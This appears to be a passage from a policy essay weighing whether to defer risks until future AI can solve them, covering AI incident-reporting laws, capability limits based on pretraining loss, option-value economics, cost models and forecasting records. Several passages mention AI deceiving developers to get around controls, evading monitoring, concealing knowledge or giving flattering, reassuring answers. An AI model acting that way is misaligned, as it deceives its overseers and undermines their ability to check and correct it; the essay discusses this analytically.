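| EU code of practice | Open-ended testing, monitoring after release, and first reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027 |
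| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audits, from 2028 |

The American deadlines come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the news site The Paypers. The audit date comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Incident reporting potentially has the widest reach of California's measures, because both companies and members of the public can file reports. This could help with hazards noticed by someone outside the company. But the law limits which incidents count. For example, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The flattering version of GPT-4o would not have qualified as an incident.

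If the Illinois audits check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will miss the risks the framework leaves out. Auditors could find more by asking which incidents in the past year the framework had not covered, much as regulators could do for chemical plants.

None of these rules makes a company hold back a model simply because nobody understands it well enough.

### Limiting capability until safeguards exist

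In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

The proposal would require approval without a named hazard. Greater capability would be enough to trigger the limit, even if no one had shown that a company's next model could help build a weapon or escape control. The European chemicals law uses tonnage as a trigger in a similar way. The proposal would also postpone the activity itself, rather than let it proceed and leave its risk to be dealt with later.

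A gate like this needs a measure of capability, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests using how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to give a probability to each possible next fragment of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p over many fragments, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

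According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.99 on a collection of its private code at the time of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. That is a perplexity of about 2.7, equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. At a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not cross the first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone.

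Loss helps developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls loss a good candidate for one measure of progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that AI should not improve itself without human oversight, but he sees three problems with using loss as a limit. Loss does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards answers with high scores. Developers can change the number by adjusting the training or the format of the test. And a limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

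Figures from Kaplan's article, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, show how large the gap can be for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. It would also have missed the sycophancy update, because OpenAI made that update by changing the later training. A better measure of capability might still miss behaviour that appears only when agents work together. A capability gate therefore can't replace open-ended testing and monitoring.

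Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan would add measures of overall capability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. They seem to disagree mainly about how much the limit should depend on loss.

Checking compliance may be harder. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the trends can be compared across companies but the figures cannot. The OpenAI essays do not name an outside body to verify the results, whereas Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at what Altman and Brockman called "a real competitive cost", so Downes (2026) goes too far in a commentary on their essay that dismisses the proposal as a fancy way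 of saying that there are no limits. But a company that sets its own limit, measures its own progress and judges its own safeguards can also decide when it may proceed.

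## Comparing the cost of acting now with the cost of waiting

Protection against an unidentified hazard costs money whether or not the hazard exists. The last premise of the argument for deferral, that waiting costs less than acting now, is therefore a claim about expected costs. Economists have studied such claims since the 1970s, first about forests and later about climate policy.

### The value of keeping a choice open

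In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible choice carries a hidden loss when better information is on its way, because the choice can't be changed in response. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) made the same point about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner is not risk-averse.

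The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that could become farmland. Suppose clearing it today is worth $200 million. Leaving it standing yields $20 million over the next ten years, by which time scientists will know whether its plants contain valuable genetic information. There is a 50% chance that they do, in which case the standing forest is worth another $300 million. If they don't, it is worth another $40 million, and clearing it then would bring in $120 million.

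A planner who must make a final decision today would value the standing forest at $190 million (20 + 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 40) and would clear it. If the planner can wait, and clear the forest only if its genetic information proves worthless, waiting is worth $230 million (20 + 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 120), which is more than committing today to either clearing or preserving it.

The $40 million gap between keeping the forest with a chance to reconsider and keeping it forever is the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If E stands for an average over everything that might turn out to be true, and B for the later benefit of each choice, then:

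option value = E[max(B(keep), B(clear))] − max(E[B(keep)], E[B(clear)])

The first term is the result of choosing after learning, and the second is the result of choosing before. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns first can still make the choice they would have made without learning.

Fisher points out that waiting has this value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and is still free to act on it. Both conditions are hard to meet when the hazard has not been identified. Somebody has to be looking for it, which British officials long failed to do with BSE, and the activity must not have grown too large to change.

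In the forest example, option value is a reason to postpone the activity, but with pollution, failing to act can be the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe lakes that take in too many nutrients. The trout recover if the pollution stops early enough, though perhaps only after many years. Otherwise, a less desirable fish may permanently replace them. An authority that controls the pollution can allow it again if it learns that the lake was never in danger, but if it waits to act, it may be unable to bring the trout back.

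### Money spent on needless protection

However, an authority that builds a treatment plant to control pollution cannot get its money back. This is a reason to delay buying equipment that may turn out to be useless. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies the conflict between this reason to wait and the irreversible damage that favors polluting less today.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, compares the two costs in a numerical example. A policy costing $2 billion would stop the release of 300,000 tons of a pollutant each year. The pollutant breaks down at 2% a year, and each ton is expected to do $20 of harm for every year it remains. In ten years, regulators will learn whether the true figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. At an interest rate of 4%, stopping the pollution now would prevent harm with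 an expected present value of $2.5 billion, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now.

But if the regulators wait, there is a 50% chance they will learn that the policy isn't worth its cost, and they will never have to pay for it. In today's money, waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion of spending and adds $1.24 billion of harm, so it is slightly better. Small changes to the example can reverse the result:

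| Change to the example | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | $87 million |
| The pollutant breaks down at 1% a year | Act now | $162 million |
| Regulators can recover 90% of the cost if they reverse the policy | Act now | $98 million |
| The harm turns out to be $0 or $40 per ton | Wait | $506 million |

The last row shows that widening the range while keeping the average the same makes waiting more attractive, which is surprising because greater uncertainty seems like a reason for caution. If the news in year ten is bad, the regulators adopt the policy then, so acting early would have prevented only ten years of pollution. If the news is good, acting early would have wasted the whole $2 billion, and a wider range makes the good news better.

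This reasoning assumes that the policy will work as well in ten years as it would today, for the same price, and that the harm in the meantime is limited. Those assumptions are reasonable for a pollutant that builds up slowly, but not for a hazard that could do most of its damage in year five.

Other models lead to different conclusions. Saphores and Carr found that regulators should curb emissions immediately when uncertainty about the environment is large enough, and that no simple rule applies when it is small. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, says he knows of no easy formula. Whether to act now or wait depends on how long the damage lasts, how much of the spending is recoverable and how quickly people learn.

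### A model of the choice

A simple model can show how these quantities affect a decision to wait for future AI. Suppose a company is about to launch a product that may be hazardous, and can add protection now at a cost, C, of $10 million. If it waits instead, one of three things happens:

- Harm strikes before any protection exists. This has probability h and costs L, which is $200 million.
- No harm strikes first, and the AI arrives in time. Given that no harm has struck, this has probability q. The fix then costs c, which is only $1 million.
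- No harm strikes first, but the AI doesn't arrive in time. The company then needs a late fix costing K, which is $40 million because customers have come to depend on the product.

The expected cost of waiting is:

hL + (1 − h)[qc + (1 − q)K]

If h is 2% and q is 90%, waiting costs $8.8 million, so the company should wait. If q is 80% instead, waiting costs $12.6 million, so the company should pay for protection now. The break-even value of q is high, about 87%, because the late fix costs 40 times as much as the AI's fix.

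The result is even more sensitive to h, the chance that harm comes first. If h rises to 5% while q stays at 90%, waiting costs $14.7 million. Even if the AI were certain to arrive, waiting would cost about $11 million, so the company should still act now. In this example, once h is above about 4.5%, acting now is cheaper than waiting, however likely the AI is to arrive.

Faster AI progress strengthens the case for deferral because a shorter wait lowers h. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% a year and q is 90%. Waiting then costs less if the AI arrives within about two and a half years, but not if it takes five.

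C must also include whatever people give up by acting now. If the product is a useful medicine and the only way to act now is to postpone it, C could be much higher than $10 million. If C were $20 million, waiting would be cheaper in all three cases above.

In the model so far, protection bought today always works, which is doubtful when nobody knows what the hazard is. Suppose instead that it has a 50% chance of working, and that if it fails, the company faces the same costs as if it had waited. Acting now then costs $10 million plus half the cost of waiting, so it is worthwhile only if waiting costs more than $20 million. Waiting costs less than that in all three cases. This is a good argument against spending heavily on a guess about a particular hazard, but a weaker one against general measures such as containment, which can work without a correct guess.

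### When the harm has no limit

If the possible harm, L, were $20 billion instead of $200 million, the company should act now whenever the chance of harm, h, was above about one in 2,200, even if the AI was certain to arrive. As L grows, waiting is justified only at lower values of h, and q matters less.

Human extinction is the extreme case because it would eliminate all later choices. *Option value an introductory guide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that people have used option value to argue for reducing existential risk.

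If L has no upper limit, any chance of harm, however small, makes the expected cost of waiting infinite. But protection is never perfect, so the expected cost of acting is also infinite, and the formula cannot rank the two choices. A more sensible approach is to compare the total probability of catastrophe under each choice. This usually favours protection, but it could favour going ahead if the activity reduces some other catastrophic risk, for example by helping scientists stop a deadly pandemic.

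A similar problem arises when people suspect that damage will become catastrophic beyond some unknown threshold. Pindyck thinks this favours earlier and stronger action, but he asks in earnest how much stronger it should be, and whether countries should cut greenhouse gas emissions to their 1930 levels.

### When nobody knows the chance of harm

Managers can easily work out the value of h at which their decision would change, even though nobody can calculate h itself for an unidentified hazard. With q at 90%, the company in the example should act now if h is above 2.6%. Its managers can then ask whether they have good evidence that h is lower than that.

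A clean record rarely provides that evidence. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that h is below 2.6% takes about 115 periods without harm, each as long as the planned wait. For a five-year wait, that is 575 years of experience with similar products. A company with many similar products could reach that total sooner by pooling their records.

The chance that the safety analysis is flawed can also change the decision. If the company's experts put h at 0.1%, but there is a one in ten chance that they are wrong and h is really 30%, the overall chance of harm is about 3.1% and the company should act now.

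Waiting can still be useful when the probabilities are unknown, because people may learn them later. But someone has to estimate when that will happen. In *Fixing global carbon emissions*, Yohe and colleagues criticise studies of how to hedge against climate disasters for relying on "arbitrary assumptions" about how and when the future will become clearer. They contrast these studies with work that looks for "robust" policies, which do reasonably well across a wide range of possible futures.

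### Cheap partial measures

The company doesn't have to choose between full protection and none. It could launch the product in one city and keep the ability to withdraw it. Suppose this costs $1 million, halves the chance of early harm and, because fewer customers come to depend on the product, halves the cost of a late fix. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are then:

| Chance of early harm (h) | Chance that AI arrives in time (q) | Full protection now | Wait | Partial measure, then wait |
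|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| 2% | 80% | 10 | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| 5% | 90% | 10 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
| 5% | 80% | 10 | 18.4 | 10.7 |

The partial measure beats waiting in every row and beats full protection in every row but the last. It is therefore a robust choice for a company that doesn't know h or q very well. But the benefit depends on how much a measure reduces the danger. A small launch, for example, would do little about a hazard that can spread from a single city.

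Pindyck finds something similar in a version of his pollution example where regulators can cut emissions by any amount and each further ton costs more to cut. It is better to wait if the first ton costs $4,000, but at $1,000 it is better to begin at once with a cut of about 60%.

### The dispute over when to cut emissions

In the 1990s, climate economists debated whether to wait for better technology. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) proposed new paths for stabilising atmospheric carbon dioxide in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*. In these paths, emissions would follow the usual forecasts for some years and then fall more steeply than in earlier paths.

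*Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases* (1997), a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), compares the two paths for a carbon dioxide limit of 550 parts per million, about twice the pre-industrial level. The earlier path allowed emissions of 870 billion tonnes of carbon from 1991 to 2100, and the new one allowed 990 billion. The report also explains why a later start could be cheaper. Power stations last for decades, and scrapping them early is wasteful. New technology should make each tonne cheaper to cut. Economists also discount future costs, so at 4% a year, a $100 bill due in 50 years counts as only $14 today.

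Because cuts started later, the new path to 550 parts per million produced more warming until about 2050 than the old path to 750. By 2100 the two paths to 550 differed by up to 0.2°C in temperature and 4 centimetres in sea level, according to the IPCC's *Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions*. The safe limit might also turn out to be lower. If countries put off cuts for a couple of decades and then had to stay below 450, they might have to scrap much of what they had built in the meantime. Scrapping it would be the equivalent of the expensive late fix in the model.

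The later path deferred some of the cuts but still required immediate action: cleaner new power stations, steady funding for research, and the use of any measure that paid for itself.

Critics objected that in the models behind this advice, technology progressed at the same rate with or without limits on emissions. If companies develop clean technology because limits make it profitable, then postponing limits to wait for the technology also delays it. Technology may also get cheaper as manufacturers learn from making more of it, which is called learning by doing. Michael Grubb and other researchers concluded that, in some circumstances, these effects justified making some emissions cuts earlier.

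Better models did not settle the dispute. According to the IPCC, progress from research is a reason to make more of the cuts later. Progress from learning by doing has two opposite effects. It makes future cuts cheaper, but it also makes each cut today more valuable, because that cut helps to bring the cost down. *Technological Change and the Timing of Mitigation Measures* (Grubler and Messner, 1998) confirmed the emissions path that Wigley and colleagues had found. *The Optimal Timing of Greenhouse Gas Emission Abatement* (Tol, 1997) found that the cheapest plan usually starts gently and becomes stricter, even with learning by doing.

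The price of solar panels has fallen by more than 90% since the mid-1990s, while global installed capacity has grown more than a thousandfold. By the usual rule of thumb, the price falls by about 20% each time total production doubles. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would leave the price at 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its starting level.

Wigley and colleagues were right that later emissions cuts could be much cheaper. But Japan, Germany and other countries subsidised solar panels while they were still expensive, creating the demand that let manufacturers expand and learn. If every country had waited for prices to fall, they would probably have fallen much later. The price record alone cannot show how much later, because production, research and time all advanced together.

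Plans to rely on future AI also depend on where the improvement comes from. Companies will make AI more capable for commercial reasons, whether or not anyone pays for safety research. But using AI to find and fix hazards may, like solar power, require early spending, in this case on test cases, trained staff and practice. In the model, suppose h is 2% and q is 80%, and the company can spend $2 million on such preparation to raise q to 95%. The expected cost of waiting, including the preparation, falls from $12.6 million to $8.9 million. Waiting is then cheaper than full protection, but only because the company prepared in advance.

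## What a prediction that future AI will solve a problem must establish

In the cost model, a company facing a 2% chance of early harm should wait for AI only if the chance of a fix arriving in time, q, is above about 87%. Anyone who justifies waiting by saying that future AI will solve the problem is therefore claiming that q is high. That claim has several parts, and people can check most of them separately.

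### Five conditions and a deadline

Take a company that sells a new coating for food packaging. Nobody knows whether the substances it breaks down into will harm people. The company expects AI to find out within five years, and to design a safer coating if necessary. Five things then have to go right:

1. AI becomes capable enough by that date.
2. Its abilities cover this kind of problem. An AI that proves theorems may still lack data on what a chemical does in the body over ten years.
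3. People can tell a correct answer from a wrong one.
4. People can trust the AI to give its best answer. An AI might conceal what it knows, or have learned in training that reassuring answers get better ratings.
5. People with the power to act on the answer do so. The company has to change the coating, or a regulator has to make it.

All of this also has to happen before the coating does serious harm.

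If each of the five conditions has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A 90% chance of meeting the deadline lowers this to 53%. To reach 87% on the five conditions alone, the company would need to be about 97% sure of each.

The least likely condition matters most. If adoption has a 50% chance and the other four conditions each have a 90% chance, the chance that all five hold is 33%. Making capability certain would raise that to 36%, while raising adoption to 70% would raise it to 46%.

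Multiplying probabilities like this can also mislead when the conditions depend on each other. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be very powerful. If it does, each of five conditions has a 90% chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each condition then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the five gives 3%. The correct probability that all five hold is about 30%, because the conditions tend to hold or fail together.

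Forecasters do make this kind of mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls giving AI a 7% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by December 2027. He had suspected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas, but AI did both in 2026.

The other mistake is to leave out routes to success. If the AI route has a 59% chance of success and human chemists would find a fix in 30% of the remaining cases, the total chance is 71%. But the chemists have that 30% chance only if somebody pays them to keep looking, so a company can't count on them while cutting its own research because it expects AI to solve the problem.

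A forecaster can guard against both mistakes by estimating the total directly and comparing it with the product. If the two differ widely, at least one of the estimates needs rechecking.

### Predicting a discovery without making it

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that nobody can predict future knowledge. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out his argument in three steps: the growth of knowledge influences human history, nobody can predict that growth by rational methods, and so nobody can predict history. Popper defended the second step by arguing that if we could predict a future discovery, we would already have made it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he applied this to any scientific predictor, "human or otherwise". If he was right, even a superintelligent AI could not predict its own future results.

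Mises Wire objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things we don't know yet, then we don't know any of it now, but we can't infer from this how much of it there will be.

People can expect a solution without knowing its content. In the early twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. Similarly, anyone who has heard of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, can predict that someone will eventually prove it without knowing the proof.

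The reply is weaker when the discovery depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. The University of Turku's *The Hard Problem of Future of Science* gives the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Anyone predicting the theory in 1901 would have needed to know its equations to say what they were predicting. But astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way they couldn't explain, so someone could sensibly have predicted that an explanation would be found.

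So Popper's argument doesn't rule out the claim that AI will solve a named problem. It is a stronger objection to predictions about unidentified hazards, because nobody can name the problem. The food company can only predict that AI will find whatever hazards its coating has, and it can't tell from a short list of findings whether AI has found them all. It could make the weaker prediction that scientists will know more about coatings in 2031, which is almost certainly true but gives no reason to think that the new knowledge will protect anyone.

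Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law of nature, since a trend can end when the conditions behind it change. Forecasts of AI capability rely on trends. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. This is the product of three annual changes: hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms make each unit of computing go three times as far. Spending could stop growing if investors lost interest, but the other two factors should still cut the cost of running a given AI task by three quarters each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

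Popper would probably have accepted such forecasts in a conditional form, such as "if spending keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at this rate, AI will have this much computing power by that date." A company that relies on a forecast like this should keep checking whether the condition still holds.

### Most forecasters expected too little

Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take 6 to 18 months to come true would have done well.

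| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
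| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI's progress in mathematics surprised people the most. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. A year later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040.

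On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Four days later, OpenAI released AI solutions to two more problems. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, 2026) calls them the two big open problems in optimisation. One solution is a faster kind of algorithm for linear programming, the mathematics of making the best use of limited resources. The other disproves a long-standing conjecture about the shortest paths along the edges of many-sided shapes.

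Some sceptics have changed their minds about AI forecasting. Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he puts them close to human performance and gives their success with open mathematical problems as one reason.

This record is strong evidence against assuming that AI progress will be slow, but it doesn't show that forecasters will always guess too low. Todd attributes many of his own errors to not knowing in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last. It did, so forecasts on many different measures were wrong in the same direction. These errors are closer to one large surprise than to a dozen independent ones.

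The forecasts also concern tasks that AI could already do to some extent, and finding an unidentified hazard in a new product may not be one of them. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that people who extrapolate only from what AI already does will badly underestimate its progress on tasks it cannot yet do. That is a reason not to dismiss the company's hope, but the company still has no date to plan around.

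### Gains shrink between the task and the result

The evidence on whether greater capability produces results is much less encouraging. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two went on to produce. With every generation of tool in use, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, which are bundles of related changes, rose by 180%, but projects rose by 50%, and releases, the finished versions that people can install, by only 30%.

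New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the pattern could differ.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code and decide to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 means not easily. In the standard formula, if both inputs count equally and both start at 1, then:

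output = [(A^−3 + H^−3) / 2]^(−1/3)

Here A is the AI-made input and H is human effort. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25 (1 − 1/0.25 = −3). If H stays at 1, output rises by 24% when A rises to 2.8, and by only 26% even if A becomes infinite. If A rises to 2.8 and H doubles to 2, output rises by 127%.

The equal weights are only an illustration, but the lesson applies to any plan that relies on AI for protection. If an AI gave the food company's safety team three times as many possible hazards to investigate, the team might not find many more real ones with the same staff and laboratory.

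Review also seems to be the bottleneck for AI's work in ordinary companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that reviews took longer and a larger share of the code needed revision after firms adopted AI agents.

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report a similar gap in profits. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. The share reporting added profit was about the same in 2025, even though the share of organisations using AI widely had since grown from 38% to 44%. The answers are self-reported, and an investment made this year may not pay off until later.

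Recent predictions have underestimated AI's capabilities, but others have overestimated how quickly it would be adopted. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously replace them, perhaps within ten years. According to *Leaders Need to Stop Pretending They Can Predict the Future* (2026), the United States now has about 10% more radiologists than it did in 2016.

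Economists expect the gap to persist. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave very rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance. Assuming that progress happens, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by about 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% without that assumption.

Sales of ordinary software and company profits are imperfect guides to safety work. If people were falling ill from a food coating, the company and its regulator would move much faster than a firm deciding whether to reorganise its accounts department. But urgency doesn't guarantee adoption. CFC manufacturers spent years resisting a warning that turned out to be correct.

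### Why checkable answers are the strongest case

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At five seconds a line, a person would need more than two and a half years to read it without a break, but nobody had to. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that they certified the proof the day after its release.

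For a problem like this, meeting the third condition makes the fourth almost unnecessary, because people who can reliably check an answer don't need to trust the AI that produced it. Adoption is also easy, because a correct proof settles the theorem.

Checking also lets people use an unreliable AI. Suppose an AI solves a problem correctly on only 1% of its attempts. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. There should be about five correct answers, and a perfect checker will find them. If the checker also passes 1% of the wrong answers, it will approve about five of those, so about half of the answers it approves will be wrong. Without a checker, people would have no way to choose among the 500 answers. Developers can also use a good automatic checker to train the next model by rewarding answers that pass.

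Claims about most hazards can be only partly checked. If an AI reports a flaw in a program and supplies an attack that exploits it, engineers can run the attack to confirm the flaw. If it reports that a coating releases a poison when heated, a chemist can heat a sample and test for the poison. But no such experiment can confirm that the program has no other flaws or that the coating has no other dangers. An AI's report of a danger is therefore easier to trust than its assurance that everything is safe, but a company that wants to go ahead usually needs the assurance of safety.

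The same difficulty affects AI-run safety research, where a plausible but wrong method for aligning AI could pass every test people know how to give it.

### Is it hype?

Some critics think predictions about future AI serve mainly to win investment and avoid regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, "the argument to end all other arguments". It says people use AGI to justify large costs today by pointing to solutions that AGI will offer later, whereas promoters of earlier technologies at least had to show how the technology would solve the problem. It also argues that tests such as FrontierMath are poor evidence for promises to cure cancer, because they contain only closed questions with clear answers.

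In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a related criticism of "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some vague point in the distant future. Nobody can check such a promise now, so attention and investment can continue for a long time. Ordinary hype leads to disappointment fairly soon, when a product fails to match its advertising.

The record contradicts part of this criticism. High scores on FrontierMath turned out to be a good sign of mathematical ability, since AI went on to solve problems whose answers nobody knew. The AI Now Institute also cites a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. They may be right, but the researchers who expected AI to solve a great mathematical problem in about 2054 were wrong by almost three decades. Some bold claims were also easy to check.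 Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

The critics' case is stronger on the later conditions. An AI that earns a high test score or proves the Riemann hypothesis has not cured cancer, and a cure would still depend on experiments, trials and doctors. Genewein and colleagues, who build AI themselves, concede that superintelligence would not be omnipotent and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

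A financial motive is a reason to check a prediction, but it doesn't make the prediction false. Company leaders had the strongest motive to exaggerate, yet in Todd's comparison their predictions were more accurate than the superforecasters'. What they predicted still often arrived late. If a two-year promise slipped by the same proportion as some of their six-month ones, it would take six years. That could easily change a company's decision, since even a five-year wait was too long in the cost model.

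One of the AI Now Institute's own examples suggests that a better way to tell hype from a serious forecast is to check whether it sets goals it can later be judged against. In the 1980s, the US government spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was supposed to produce general advances in AI. The programme had set its own goals, so people could later see that it had failed even by those.

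### Making the claim assessable

The prediction "AI will make our coating safe" can never be proved wrong because it has no deadline or test. The food company could instead say: "By the end of 2029, an AI system will predict which of our coating's 200 known breakdown products damage human cells. An outside laboratory will then test all 200, and at least 95% of the predictions will be correct. If not, we will stop selling the coating."

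This version specifies a problem, a date, a test of success, what counts as failure and what happens if the prediction fails. Forecasters, possibly AI systems themselves, can give it a probability. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. Its performance on conditional questions, such as what would follow if one party won, is less clear. A decision to defer a risk raises a conditional question, namely whether protection will arrive before the harm if the company starts selling now.

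The company's test covers only breakdown products that somebody has already listed. To find out whether AI can notice hazards that nobody has described, researchers could train a model only on documents from before 1974, give it descriptions of 50 products then on sale, including CFC sprays, and ask what harm each might do. They would need to include products that turned out to be harmless, since a model that flagged every product would also flag CFCs. Good results would be much better evidence than a high score in mathematics that the model could find the next hazard, though they would not prove it.

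The date should leave enough time to try another solution if the AI fails. If the company needs two years to replace its coating and wants people protected by 2031, it has to decide by 2029 whether the AI has failed. It could also set a smaller test for 2027, such as 80% accuracy on 50 of the substances, to find out early if progress is too slow.

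## Licensing reactors on confidence in future waste disposal

If a promised method of waste disposal never arrives, shutting down a reactor does not remove the waste it has already produced. Nuclear fuel stops producing energy efficiently after four to six years in a reactor. This spent fuel emits enough radiation to kill a person standing nearby within minutes, and it stays dangerous for thousands of years. In the 1970s the United States was licensing reactors but had nowhere to put the fuel permanently.

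Spent fuel was a known hazard. Physicists understood what it was and roughly how long it would last, and only permanent protection was missing. Regulators let reactors keep producing waste because they expected someone to build a repository, a network of deep tunnels where the waste could stay for good. This is a clear case of deferring a risk, and almost fifty years of results are now available to compare with that expectation.

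### A promise in two parts

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop granting operating licences until it had determined that reactor waste posed no undue risk. The NRC refused in 1977, arguing that the law required such a finding only when it licensed a repository. But it also said it would stop licensing reactors if it lost reasonable confidence that the waste "can and will in due course be disposed of safely", a policy quoted in its *Waste Confidence Decision Update* (2010).

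"Can" is a claim about engineering, and "will" is a claim about what governments and voters will do. The two fared very differently.

Two nuclear plants, Vermont Yankee and Prairie Island in Minnesota, wanted to keep more spent fuel on site. Their licences were due to expire between 2007 and 2009. In 1979 a federal appeals court told the NRC to consider whether there would be somewhere else to put the fuel by then and, if not, whether it could safely stay where it was.

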